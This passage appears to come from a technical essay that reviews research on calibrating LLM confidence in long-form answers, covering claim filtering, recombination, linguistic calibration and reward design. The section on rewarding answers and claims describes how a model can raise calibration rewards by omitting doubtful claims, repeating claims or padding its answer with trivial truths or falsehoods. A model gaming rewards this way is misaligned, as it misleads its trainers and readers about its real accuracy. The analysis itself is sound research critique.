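*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also tests refusal. Llama3-8B refused the 10% of biography requests with the least confident answers. The share of true claims rose from 0.475 to 0.485 when confidence was based on semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The share rose to 0.528 when confidence was based on the confidences of individual claims, which apparently blend agreement and self-assessment.

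The second figure is hard to believe. Even if every claim in the refused answers had been false, the average over answers would have risen only to 0.475/0.9, or 0.528, which is the same as the reported figure. For Mistral-7B, the reported figure rises from 0.403 to 0.465, but the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.448. Pooling the claims could explain this if the refused answers were unusually long, but almost all the claims in those answers would still have to be false.

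In another test, three models answered each question and the answer with the highest confidence was selected. The table shows the share of true claims and how many of the selected answers came from Mistral-7B, the least accurate of the three.

| Selection | Biographies: true | Biographies: from Mistral | WildHallu: true | WildHallu: from Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Qwen2-7B, the best model | 0.502 | 0% | 0.701 | 0% |
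| Semantic entropy | 0.484 | 37% | 0.671 | 44% |
| Claim confidences | 0.556 | 23% | 0.752 | 27% |

Selecting between models by semantic entropy did worse than always using Qwen2-7B, partly because it chose Mistral so often. Choosing between models requires a confidence of 0.8 to mean the same thing for all of them, so a good ranking within each model is not enough.

### Deleting and recombining claims

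Bouchard and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when a filter deletes the claims with the lowest confidence scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. Accuracy also rose for the other models and questions, by varying amounts. Filters based on agreement generally worked best, and those based on a separate question about each claim worked worst.

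By the same figures, about 72 of every 100 claims were true before filtering. The filter kept 50 claims, about 45 of them true, so it deleted about 27 true claims along with 23 false ones. A biography shrank from about 22 claims to 11, and on average one of those was still false. If the remaining errors were independent, only about 31% of the filtered biographies would be free of errors. The student might accept this, but the editor would need a stricter filter, such as one with a conformal guarantee.

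Bouchard and colleagues consider their better scores effective for ranking and filtering but too poorly calibrated to use as probabilities, so a rule such as "keep every claim above 0.80" would require recalibrating the scores first. Always deleting half the claims avoids the need for recalibration, but it removes that many even when few are false.

Recombination is meant to recover some of the lost content by drawing on several answers. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, each model answers a question five times, a filter keeps the confident claims from all five, and a language model such as GPT-4o combines them into a new text. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 0.475 to 0.501 for Llama3-8B, from 0.403 to 0.441 for Mistral-7B and from 0.502 to 0.575 for Qwen2-7B. These gains are much smaller than those in Bouchard and colleagues' test, but the new texts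 may have kept more claims. The paper doesn't report how many they contain.

The paper suggests that better-calibrated models gain more from recombination and gives Qwen2 as an example. Its results hardly support this. On biographies, agreement was no better calibrated for Qwen2-7B than for Llama3-8B, although it ranked Qwen2-7B's claims slightly better. Recombination also risks confusing people who share a name. If one sample describes Dick Hanley the swimmer and another the footballer, the filter could keep accurate claims about both, and the new text could attribute them all to one man.

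Deletion also hides doubt from the reader. Someone who asked about the chemist's prize learns nothing about it from the filtered answer, although a claim with a 60% chance of being true might have been worth checking. A claim that passed the filter with a confidence of 0.85 reads like an established fact. Hedging avoids both problems by keeping each claim and stating its probability.

### Judging a text by its readers' predictions

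A hedge helps only if readers interpret it correctly. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its texts enable readers to make calibrated predictions.

In their definition, someone reads a text $z$ and later faces a related question $x$, such as where the chemist was born. The reader gives a probability to each possible answer. With $\hat{y}$ for the answer the reader considers most likely, $f(x,z)$ for the probability the reader gives it, and $y$ for the correct answer, the simplest version of the condition is

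$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid f(x,z) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

If readers are 60% sure of an answer after reading the model's texts, they should be right 60% of the time. A stricter version requires the probabilities of all possible answers to be calibrated jointly. Band and colleagues connect these conditions to decisions. A doctor with calibrated predictions can correctly estimate the expected loss from each treatment and choose accordingly. Weaker versions of calibration guarantee less.

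Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, was trained in two stages. In the first, called summary distillation, the model writes several paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model condenses them into one summary that expresses more confidence in claims that appear more often. If nine out of ten paragraphs give Vienna as a person's birthplace, the summary might state this with 90% confidence. Llama then learns to write such summaries directly, without first writing the separate paragraphs.

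The second stage, decision-based reinforcement learning, turns a trivia question into a request for a paragraph. Llama writes the paragraph, and a simulated reader made of two trained language models lists the possible answers in it and assigns each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If the paragraph leads the reader to assign 60% to Vienna and 40% to Salzburg, the reward is −0.51 if Vienna is correct and −0.92 if Salzburg is. If the reader assigns 99% to Vienna and 1% to Salzburg, the rewards are −0.01 and −4.6. The average reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

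The table compares both stages against a version of the same base model trained only to give correct answers. In the first three rows, people or a simulated reader answer questions after reading a paragraph. The last row uses claims from a biography task that the models weren't trained on.

| Test | Correctness training: accuracy | ECE | Stage 1: accuracy | ECE | Stage 2: accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
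| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Claims in biographies | 39.9% | 0.601 | 44.5% | 0.301 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

In every row, the ECE after correctness training is almost exactly the error rate. The two match when a text contains no hedges and readers believe all of it, so almost any hedging would have lowered the ECE. The improvement from the first stage to the second is better evidence for the reward. The second-stage model also expressed a wide range of confidences on the trivia questions, so it hadn't just learned to state its average accuracy.

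Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar material. GPT-4, which had no special training and was only told to indicate its uncertainty, did better on biographies (76% accuracy and an ECE of 0.210). Band and colleagues also attribute the first stage's accuracy gain on biographies to less precise claims that still count as correct. For example, a model can become more accurate by writing "born in Austria" instead of "born in Vienna".

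Linguistic calibration comes close to claim-level calibration when each question is about one claim and readers adopt the confidence stated in the text. But if a model uses "fairly sure" for claims that are true 70% of the time, and readers take it to mean 90%, the readers' predictions will be overconfident even though the claims are calibrated. Band and colleagues note that many of their model's hedges were percentages, which leave little room for misreading.

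The result also depends on which questions are asked. A claim nobody asks about has no effect, whereas in a claim-level pool it counts as much as any other. An omission can lower the logarithmic reward, because a reader can't give the correct answer much probability if the text doesn't mention it. It doesn't necessarily worsen calibration, since a reader who reports being very uncertain can still be calibrated.

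Testing the response-level targets would require asking readers different questions. For the all-true probability, one would ask how likely the text is to contain no errors, and for the expected fraction true, what share of its claims they expect to be true. Accurate predictions about single facts don't determine the all-true probability, for the same reason that claim confidences don't. An average over all questions can also hide differences between subjects, as pooled claim-level calibration does.

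### Rewarding answers and rewarding claims

Most rewards for stated confidence apply to an answer that is simply right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula for a common one, called RLCR. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one,

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The model's reward is one point for a correct answer, minus its Brier score. If it is correct with probability $p$ and states exactly that, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. It therefore can't gain by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. But it learns only from the confidences it states during training, so if it always states 0.9, training is unlikely to move it to 0.4, even when 0.4 would earn more.

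Two other papers change parts of this reward:

- *CalibraRL* (2026) combines correctness with a Brier penalty so that a wrong answer never earns more than −1, however low its confidence. Refusals get a separate reward based on how many of the model's other answers to the same question were correct.
- *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains confidences for dividing work between a small model and a large one. It compares each stated confidence with the success rate of several answers to the same question. If six out of ten are correct, the target for all ten is 0.6. This shows how hard the question is for the model, which is useful for deciding whether to pass it on, but gives the model no reason to be less confident in its four wrong answers.

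*LoVeC* scores each sentence instead. With $f_i$ for the graded factuality of sentence $i$, its reward is a rescaled version of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

The training method GRPO then compares each answer's average with those of other answers to the same question. In an answer with 20 sentences, correcting the confidence of one sentence changes only one of the 20 values being averaged, so the feedback on each sentence is weak.

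A model can raise such rewards by changing what it writes instead of improving its confidences. The next table shows the average effect of four such changes to the chemist's answer, assuming that every confidence is right. The first measure, the log score, applies the formula above to claims, and scores closer to zero are better. The second, the fraction of claims that are true, rewards only accuracy. The third applies the RLCR formula to the event that every claim is true, treating errors as independent except that the Vienna claim entails the Austria claim.

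| Change to the answer | Log score per claim | Fraction true | RLCR on the all-true event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.45 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Leave out the prize | −0.39 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Repeat the birth year four times | −0.39 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Add four obvious truths | −0.25 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Add four obvious falsehoods, each at 0 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |

Leaving out a doubtful claim raises all three rewards, the all-true reward most. Repetition and trivial claims raise only the two averages. Obvious falsehoods raise the log score as much as obvious truths do, because the model can classify both with equal confidence. *LoVeC* allows this by design. It doesn't penalize a false sentence if the model gives it low confidence, because the low confidence lets readers spot it.

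The graded version of the reward also favours sentences that are wholly true or wholly false over mixed ones, even when the confidence in the mixed one is the best possible. A sentence that is half true and gets a confidence of exactly 0.5 scores −0.69, while one that is entirely true and gets a confidence near 1 scores almost 0.

To discourage such shortcuts, *LoVeC* adds rewards for informativeness and correct format. Its other training method, DPO, largely avoids the problem by using pairs of answers with identical sentences but different confidences, so training doesn't reward shorter or easier sentences. The drawback is that the model doesn't learn to write better answers.

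Similar measures exist for rewards that target accuracy. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two such rewards. One scores the factuality of the whole answer on a continuous scale and adds terms for detail and relevance, so that the model doesn't give very short answers. The other is a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved evidence. Both penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how much it can shorten its answers but doesn't remove the incentive to shorten them.

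If a reward term for detail counts claims, it may encourage repetition even more. Selecting claims with Core before calculating the reward could remove repetitions and trivial claims. Band and colleagues' reward is less vulnerable to padding, because repeating the birth year shouldn't help a reader answer a question about the prize. However, each paragraph in their training had only one question, so the model had little incentive to be careful about the rest of what it wrote. This may partly explain why its calibration was worse on whole biographies.

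Rewarding whole answers suits a system that will refuse questions or pass them on. It works poorly for training confidences that readers will see next to single claims, as Wu and colleagues' experiment with step confidences showed. Claim-level training needs a verdict on each claim, which takes far more work than one verdict per answer.

### Marked claims or one score

A reader could see a number beside each claim or one number for the whole answer. Band and colleagues' test with human readers doesn't show which is better, because it compares hedged paragraphs with unhedged ones and has no version with a single overall score. Band and colleagues also told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which people don't normally do.

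The chemist's answer suggests what such a comparison might find. Suppose its confidences are right. A reader who sees only the mean and applies 0.81 to every claim would have an average Brier score of 0.154. A reader who sees each confidence would have 0.142, only slightly better. Seeing each confidence helps much more with choosing what to check. A claim picked at random has a 0.19 probability of being false, while the least certain claim has a 0.40 probability. A study in which readers only estimated how likely each claim was to be true could therefore miss most of the benefit of marking claims.

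These figures assume good confidence scores for individual claims. On SALT, token probabilities were often little better than guessing at identifying the errors within an answer. Marks based on them could direct readers to the wrong claims, and a single score for the whole answer would then be safer.

Marks also have to fit the text. *LoVeC* puts a score after each sentence, partly because sentences are easier to read than a list of extracted claims. The model writes these scores as it writes the answer, which is about 20 times faster than comparing several sampled answers. But all five claims about the chemist are in one sentence, so a score of 0.8 after it would be as ambiguous as a score for a whole answer. Shorter sentences would help, as would hedging the doubtful detail, as in "She was born in Vienna in 1934, trained as a chemist and probably won a named prize in 1971."
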